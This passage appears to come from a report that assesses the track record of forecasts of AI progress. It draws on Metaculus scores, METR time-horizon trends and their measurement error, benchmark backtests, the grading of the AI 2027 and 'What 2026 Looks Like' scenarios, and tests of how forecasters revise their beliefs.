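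The analysis found no strong evidence that forecasts with longer lead times were worse. Overall, the crowd did much worse on numerical AI questions than on Metaculus's other numerical questions. About 30% of its forecasts scored below a flat distribution over the question's whole range, although even a perfect forecaster would sometimes score below it.

In 2023 Metaculus analysed all of its resolved AI questions, in reply to a claim that its accuracy on them was "near chance". The 64 yes-or-no questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. For numerical questions Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the result be below *x*?". Lower is better for both scores.

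| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's own weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

A Brier score of 0.207 may reflect hard questions rather than poor forecasting. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The data are therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

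Metaculus's weighted forecast pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100% because crowds tend to be too cautious. This seems to improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions but worsen them on numerical ones. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus explained in a comment that the crowd was already overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and that the adjustment made it more so. The unadjusted forecast is probably better for planners who need intervals. The questions also covered AI laws, company funding and export bans, so a good average score doesn't show that the crowd can forecast AI capabilities.

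### Calibrated overall, biased on AI

The largest study of forecasting platforms appeared in PNAS in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects and lead times from hours to years. On the first three platforms, people trade contracts whose prices indicate the crowd's probability. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the main finding, that events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The study also found consistent errors in some important subjects. The platforms gave probabilities that were too high on technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low on elections, according to the Hebrew-language news report *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (Blizovsky, 2026).

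Good overall calibration is compatible with a large bias on AI, because AI questions are a small share of the total. Suppose that a platform gives 1,000 questions a probability of 30%, and 20 of them are about AI benchmarks:

| Subject | Questions given 30% | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Everything else | 980 | 294 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 306 (30.6%) |

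The platform looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though AI events happened twice as often as it forecast. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as the errors on benchmarks and computing power did in the AI Progress tournament.

Biases can even cancel within a single benchmark. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance that the best score will finish above 80% and a 30% chance that it will finish below 60%. If the crowd underestimates progress, the true chances might be 50% and 10%. Over many such pairs of forecasts, 30% of the events would happen, as forecast, so an ordinary reliability diagram would not reveal the error. To detect it, an analyst has to record which answer means faster progress, as the Open Philanthropy analysis did, or look at where outcomes fall in full forecast distributions.

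*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) argues that a market can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, and recommends the Brier score instead of calibration. But the average Brier score over a million questions could still be good even if the score on the AI questions is poor.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest in August 2026. The track record of human crowds may therefore not apply to the forecasts a government would get from such platforms today.

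### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress. It wrongly cites the 2023 MATH result as another example of underestimation. That result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so his median was slightly too high.

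Progress on tests of AI ability beat the median forecast in 12 of 15 cases across the four benchmarks of 2021, Steinhardt's two forecasts for 2023, the four XPT questions and the five AI Digest benchmarks. If the outcomes were independent, luck alone would produce 12 or more about 2% of the time. They are not independent, because MATH and MMLU each appear in three of the contests, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The errors ranged from a fourfold miss on MATH in 2022 to less than one percentage point on FrontierMath in 2025. The LEAP panel's later forecasts were again much too low, so forecasters as a whole have not simply learned to correct the bias. The AI Digest participants, who expected rapid progress, were an unusual group.

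The claim that forecasters underestimate AI progress is much less reliable outside benchmark scores. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, summarised in the Open Philanthropy analysis, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. The PNAS study's result for technology also suggests overestimation, if its questions mostly asked whether some new development would happen. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters overestimated progress only on resistance to altered images, which matters for safety. A regulator who raised every AI forecast by the same amount would therefore overestimate how quickly AI systems become robust.

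Confident individuals have overestimated capabilities too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), while a 1% forecast would have scored almost zero. But OpenAI solved one of these problems only about nine months after the deadline, so McLau was much closer than the researchers whose median forecast was 2054. Contests that ask for a full distribution over arrival dates would give credit for being closer.

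## Trend extrapolation tested on AI benchmarks

Forecasters can use a backtest to test a trend line without waiting for a forecast's deadline. They hide every result published after some past date, fit the trend to the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden results. Farmer and Lafond did this for technology costs.

Backtests tend to make a method look better than it would have been, because the analyst knows what a forecaster at the time did not, such as which benchmarks people still use and which curves turned out to fit. The old data may also have changed. In January 2026 METR re-measured a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on new tasks and lowered its estimate of the model's time horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so a backtest on the newer figures would start from a number that nobody had in 2024.

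Fithian compared several ways of estimating time horizons by holding back a fifth of the data at a time, but this was not a backtest because the statistical models didn't use release dates. The comparison can show which method best predicts how existing AI systems do on tasks left out of the fit, but not whether anyone can predict how next year's systems will do.

### Early tests on benchmark scores

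Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated benchmark scores over computing power instead of time. He fitted a trend to models trained with less computing power and used it to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks, they were off by 18 points. The average score is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. A government worried about one ability faces an error closer to 18 points. It would also need to know how much computing power future models will use. The computing power used in training doesn't capture the gains companies have since made by letting models reason for longer.

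Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They then forecast AI agents' benchmark scores in two steps, predicting a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its score from that rating. Elo ratings are calculated from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, agents with a basic setup would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

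The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to the AI Digest survey results, so the forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method did not account for longer reasoning. A 6-point error is good for a forecast made ten months ahead, but this is one outcome on one benchmark. The 33-point gap between their two forecasts reflects two different setups and has no stated probability, so it is not a prediction interval.

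### Why forecasters fit scores to an S-shaped curve

A straight line through percentage scores eventually goes above 100%. Forecasters avoid this by converting each score *p*, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

They fit a straight line to *L* and convert the forecast back, which gives an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. Suppose a benchmark starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by 2 a year:

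| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 13% | 53% | 89% | 98% |

A straight line through the first two scores would give a forecast of 24% for year 2, less than half the true figure. Steady progress on the log-odds scale therefore looks like a sudden jump to anyone thinking in percentage points, as Todd admitted he had done in his own forecasts.

The conversion also changes the width of the interval. The table uses the same uncertainty, 1 unit of log-odds either way, for three forecasts.

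| Forecast score | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% to 73% | 46 points |
| 88% | 73% to 95% | 22 points |
| 98% | 95% to 99% | 4 points |

Near saturation the interval becomes very narrow even though the forecaster knows no more about AI progress than before. It can also be wrong simply because the benchmark contains errors. If 6% of the questions have faulty answer keys, scores will probably level off around 94%, below the lower end of the last interval. A forecaster can replace *p* with *p*/*c*, where *c* is the highest attainable score, but scores from the early part of the curve are almost useless for estimating *c*.

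### The METR trend

Time horizons have no ceiling, so forecasters can fit a straight line to their logarithms. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In their data, the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models.

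The forecasts below test both rates against four later models that each set a record. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, which has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the newer tasks, and project that horizon to each later model's release date.

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 71 minutes | 80 minutes | 121 (74 to 201) |
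| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 102 | 152 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 146 | 283 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 185 | 428 | 719 (318 to 3,960) |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low for all four models, by a factor that grew to nearly four within a year, and all fell below METR's range. The four-month trend's forecasts were also too low but stayed inside the range. The four tests are not independent, because every forecast starts from the same model. That model's own 95% range is 32 to 106 minutes, and an error in its estimate would shift every forecast in the same direction. Record-setting models are also more likely than others to have been overestimated by chance.

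A confidence interval around the long-run trend would not have improved the forecast much. METR's interval for the doubling time on the old tasks is 162 to 223 days. Even a 162-day doubling time implies a time horizon of only 264 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, because the interval is calculated for a constant growth rate.

But forecasters can also overreact to signs of faster progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) recalled that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's time horizon was about two and a quarter hours on the tasks METR used then, and a model passed eight hours about six months later. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon was doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days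 historically.

METR's figures for the recent trend changed a lot when it released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. It also switched to different testing software and re-measured 14 of the 33 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
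| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR carried over its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trends became faster because estimates for old models fell while those for new ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the measured quantity changed a little. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes on the old tasks to 214 minutes on the new ones, so a forecast of 2 to 3 hours would have been right on the old tasks but wrong on the new ones.

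By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", uses a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. Faisal reports that the exponential trend has not broken. The two rates in the earlier test would have predicted roughly 6 and 25 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with a reported working week. The faster rate was much more accurate over about 19 months, but its prediction was still too low.

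### Forecast error and measurement error

A published time horizon can differ from a forecast because AI progressed faster or slower than expected, or because METR's estimate is off. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors add:

published value − forecast = (true value − forecast) + (published value − true value)

The first bracket is the forecast error and the second is the measurement error. Only their sum is visible.

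The choice of analysis can determine whether a forecast counts as a hit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) varies the analysis behind Claude Opus 4.6's published time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. A hypothetical forecast of 6 to 10 hours would miss that figure, but leaving out publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the forecast a hit. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the figure for recent models by up to 35%, which could also make the forecast a hit. The 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours is compatible with a hit, a near miss, or a miss by a factor of more than six, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was right about the model's true ability.

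The estimate depends heavily on a few tasks. The drop to about seven hours comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.) Better performance can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

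The lengths of the hardest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive to such an error, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

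The 80% time horizon is even harder to estimate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a different statistical model, in which tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and gets 80% time horizons roughly a tenth of METR's. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model gave values about twice METR's for recent AI models. He suspected the results differed because the two statistical models treat tasks with estimated lengths differently. LEAP's experts were forecasting the 80% time horizon, so part of any error in their forecasts could come from the measurement.

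Measurement error lowers a good forecaster's apparent coverage. Suppose that a forecaster gives 80% intervals extending a factor of two either side of the forecast, and that these are perfectly calibrated for the true time horizon. On a natural-log scale, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.54. The range for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a measurement error of about 0.64, if that error roughly follows a bell curve. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is

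√(0.54² + 0.64²) = 0.84

Only about 59% of the published values would then fall inside the 80% intervals. To cover 80% of them, the intervals would have to extend a factor of 2.9 in each direction. The true shortfall in coverage is probably smaller when METR uses the same tasks for every model, because the models' estimates then share some measurement error.

An analyst scoring such forecasts could record a third result, "undecided", whenever the measurement range contains an endpoint of the prediction interval. Forecasters could also predict something that needs less modelling, such as the number of long tasks a model solves. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A forecast of that count could be scored without fitting a curve, as long as METR kept the tasks the same.

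### Growth curves that fit equally well

Even perfect measurements would leave the shape of the trend uncertain. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days on one curve, while on another the first doubling also takes 131 days but each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. After three doublings, the second curve is 19 days ahead, a difference of about 10% in the time horizon, which no existing measurement could detect. After 15 doublings, it is 18 months ahead.

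*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* demonstrates the same problem with real data. It fits four curves for ability over time to the version 1.1 results. One is steady exponential growth, two allow growth to accelerate, and one levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for a 50% time horizon of one month:

| Curve | Mean date | 95% credible interval |
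|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | not given |

The exponential curve alone gives an interval 14 months wide, which ignores uncertainty about which curve is right. Including all three curves that reach the threshold widens the interval to 26 months, and including the fourth adds a chance that the threshold is never reached. The oil price forecasts that Draper compared missed for the same reason, because they ignored uncertainty about the choice of model. The intervals here are also too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as known.

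A METR researcher replied in the comments that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of these curves, and guessed that exponential or slightly faster growth would fit best. In a rerun with the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well. None of them smoothly followed the change of pace around 2024.

METR uses an exponential because, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fits much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when only the early part of the curve is available. That's a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that forecasters can't infer from the data how soon growth might slow. An exponential is a sensible central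 forecast for a year or so. At longer lead times, the interval has to come from a judgement about which curves are plausible.

The trend may also change because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. At a doubling every 131 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. If they grew 1.3 to 3 times as fast, the yearly factor would be between 12 and about 330, compared with only 5 to 11 under the confidence interval for the doubling time. The latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth about a fifth faster than the 131-day rate, so the public record doesn't yet show a speedup of that size.

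Growth may be slower on real work. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

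The table extends Opus 4.5's time horizon from its release to December 31, 2026. The first results column uses METR's older tasks, the only ones available when Cotra made the forecast. The second uses version 1.1, which METR published two weeks later.

| Trend | Old tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | about 120 hours |

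Cotra's median implies a doubling every 174 days. The 80% quantile of 40 hours implies one every 132 days, so the forecast left only a 20% chance of faster growth. On the old tasks, the trend since 2024 was already a doubling every 109 days. That trend rested on few models, but 20% was still too low a chance for growth near that rate or faster.

A forecaster could have allowed for both possibilities by using a mixture that gave equal weight to the long-run trend and the trend since 2024. Each trend could have had an 80% interval running from half to twice its central estimate.

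| Forecast | 20% quantile | Median | 80% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend only | 13 hours | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| Trend since 2024 only | 39 hours | 62 hours | 98 hours |
| Equal mixture | 17 hours | 35 hours | 72 hours |
| Cotra | 15 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours |

The mixture's 60% interval, measured in hours, is more than twice as wide as Cotra's, mostly because the two trends give different forecasts. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours or one working week, falls near the middle of the mixture's interval. It is above the range for the long-run trend and near the edge of the other two ranges. The measurement error is large enough that the true value could be inside or outside those two ranges, and METR may still publish a higher figure for the end of the year.

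Cotra withdrew the forecast on March 5, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure it. The new estimate was weak evidence for such a large change in the forecast. Taken at face value, the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in 73 days implies a doubling time of 63 days. Leaving out the public tasks for Opus 4.6 lengthens that to about 170 days. On version 1.1, the slower long-run trend would have put Opus 4.6 at about 6.9 hours and the faster trend since 2024 at about 9.4 hours. Both are well inside METR's range, so the measurement couldn't distinguish between the two trends.

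Cotra also had other evidence, including AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. January's median looks too low. But if the November figure is about right, 100 hours was too high, and the equal mixture would have been closer than either estimate without using any information from February.

### Forecasting when an ability will emerge

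Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when an ability will appear during the training of a single model, whereas the tests above follow scores from one model to the next. The ability, induction, is continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same item earlier in the text. A simpler circuit, which attends to the previous item, forms first. Howe trained 30 tiny language models, identical except for their random starting values, and used the simpler circuit as a warning sign. Induction appeared about 975 training steps after the warning, a gap of roughly 15% of the training run.

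Howe set split conformal intervals using 15 of the models, and at 90% nominal coverage they contained the actual times for all 15 of the others. The intervals were also sharp, at 300 steps wide when the actual times ranged over 1,750 steps. With the rule fixed in advance, they then covered 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. A forecaster with true coverage of 80% would get 15 out of 15 only about 4% of the time, so this is better evidence than most records of AI forecasts provide.

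However, halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the delay between the alarm and induction 2.3 times as long, far outside the fixed interval. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional rule, under which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. This rule covered all 5 new runs, but its interval is about 1,400 steps wide for a typical run, instead of 300. In a language designed to cause false alarms, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could never learn induction. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms.

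Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursor circuits researchers already know. The test models had two layers, and Howe could train dozens of copies to measure the usual delay between the circuit forming and the ability appearing. A company training a frontier model normally does one training run at that scale, and no one has identified a circuit that reliably forms before an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

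## Forecasts of arrival dates and year-by-year scenarios

Howe could train dozens of models and count how often an interval contained the moment when an ability appeared. But human-level AI will arrive at most once, so an interval for its arrival date can produce only one hit or one miss, and that result isn't available yet.

One event would reveal little about the forecasters anyway. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

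| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

An arrival in 2029 would fall within all three forecasters' intervals. Kokotajlo would get the best interval score because his interval is the narrowest, but one result would not show whether his 80% intervals usually contain the true date. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they could not be scored if a government deliberately slowed it down.

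People also disagree about what they are forecasting. An older post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, compared two Metaculus questions whose different definitions of AGI led to forecasts about eight years apart. LEAP's panel will settle its AGI question by vote. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to define "powerful AI" itself before it could judge Anthropic's forecast. Redwood gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true and wished Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps.

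Forecasts of intermediate steps are much easier to check. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra chose five kinds of activity, such as game design and mathematics. For each, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Most long-range forecasts of AI don't include such probabilities, so reviewers have had to grade them in other ways.

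### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI progress in stages up to the end of 2027, with numbers for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a fictional company around the start of 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The basic idea is

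pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. If a metric hasn't reached its predicted level yet, an analyst can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

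A pace also converts into a new date for any later event in the scenario:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

The headline figure in February 2026 was 65%. Other ways of averaging the same results produced quite different figures, and the table shows the dates they imply.

| Average used | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the averages by category | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
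| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Mean of 15 individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the forecast date for AI taking over coding by 11 months. Averaging the individual predictions gives a faster pace because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight averaged only about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That's reasonable, but someone who thinks computing power drives everything else could defend 75%.

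The baseline for measuring pace is also uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's original published curve, which contained an error. The dates in the table also assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their own estimates for the two events to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

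The project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and put it at 70–90% in August. Part of that rise may be because, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. By November, the project estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, whereas progress on SWE-bench had lagged behind it, so a single pace figure can't describe both.

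Measuring forecast errors in time is useful for quantities that grow quickly, because a large error in amount can correspond to a short delay. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best figure was $60 billion, and *How did Leopold do* calls this forecast the clearest miss. But if revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did for several years, $60 billion is less than three months behind $100 billion. That delay would matter little to a planner who needs to know when to be ready.

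### A likely path is not an interval

Nobody can say whether a pace of 65% was a hit or a miss, because the scenario gave no range within which the true pace was expected to fall. It describes a single path, which can be unlikely even when each step is likely. For example, if a path has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening roughly as described, the whole path has only about an 11% chance.

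The most likely year can also be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2030 and there is an 80% chance that the arrival doesn't happen in 2027. Similarly, when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

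The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved. A government would make a worse mistake if it treated a scenario as a forecast with an interval, because a scenario doesn't give a range for how early or late the events might happen.

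### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It sketched each year from 2022 to 2026, so people have had longer to check it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its claims:

| Year described | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
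| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of totally correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected at longer lead times. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on the evaluator's intuition, so a few marks could easily change. The lack of probabilities is a larger problem, because 19 out of 35 would be excellent if most of the claims seemed unlikely in 2021 and poor if most seemed obvious. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that one passage of *AI 2027* was "an easy one" because it was already true at publication.

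Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical claims held up and that most of his political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would reason by writing notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, and neither happened as he described. In a similar error, *AI 2027* had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but China's leading labs still compete with each other.

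Nardo explains this by arguing that technical progress follows trends that people can extrapolate, while politics doesn't. This seems right, although most of the evidence comes from one forecaster, Kokotajlo, whom people singled out because his first scenario had come true. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and nobody grades the forgotten scenarios. Kokotajlo's record is still impressive, but it probably overstates how well a scenario chosen today would do.

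### Testing revisions before the event

Forecasters revise their probabilities long before an event happens, and an analyst can test the revisions. If someone expects to give a higher probability next month, they should raise it now. A calibrated forecaster's next revision should therefore average zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that compares two quantities. For a probability *p* that changes over time,

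movement = sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty reduction = *p*(1 − *p*) at the start − *p*(1 − *p*) at the end

On average, the two should be equal for a calibrated forecaster. To see why, take one revision from *p* to *q*. The algebra gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The average of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. This means that people who change their minds a lot should also become more certain.

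Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date goes from 10% to 30%, 60% and then 90%.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0 |

A forecaster who moves from 10% to 90% has changed their forecast by 80 percentage points and is exactly as uncertain as before. This move alone doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% will reach 90% up to one time in nine. If it happened more often, and the event then followed nine times in ten, the event would happen more than 10% of the time. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that total movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) would have to exceed 2.69 to reject calibration at the 5% level, which takes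 about eleven swings between 25% and 75%.

The test requires probabilities for a fixed date, but most people publish median dates instead. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however erratic, can show that someone is updating badly unless the analyst also knows how uncertain they were. A further problem is that median dates should drift as time passes. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about six and a half years away, so a forecaster would be right to push the date back by a year every year until AGI arrived.

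### What published revisions show

The AI Futures Project has published its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, going back years:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that both median forecasts for roughly the same milestone moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected.

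Lifland's record allows a crude version of the test for one fixed date. His probability of AGI by 2036 was a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By January 2026 it must have been just over 50%, since his median was the start of 2035. Rounding these to 10%, 20% and 50% gives movement of 0.10 and a rise in uncertainty of 0.16. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% reaches 50% at most one time in five, so the rise in his probability isn't very surprising. The 2021 figure was for "transformative AI", a slightly different milestone.

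If 20 forecasters had independently moved from 10% to 50%, that would be strong evidence that they had all started too low, because on average at most four of 20 calibrated forecasters should make that move. But if all 20 react to the same news in the same way, the effective sample size is close to one.

AI forecasters are probably closer to the second case. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and that several, along with the Metaculus community, moved them later in 2025. Forecasters also influence each other. Lifland partly attributes a 2024 revision to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, and Kokotajlo partly defers to colleagues on how fast AI's help with coding is growing.

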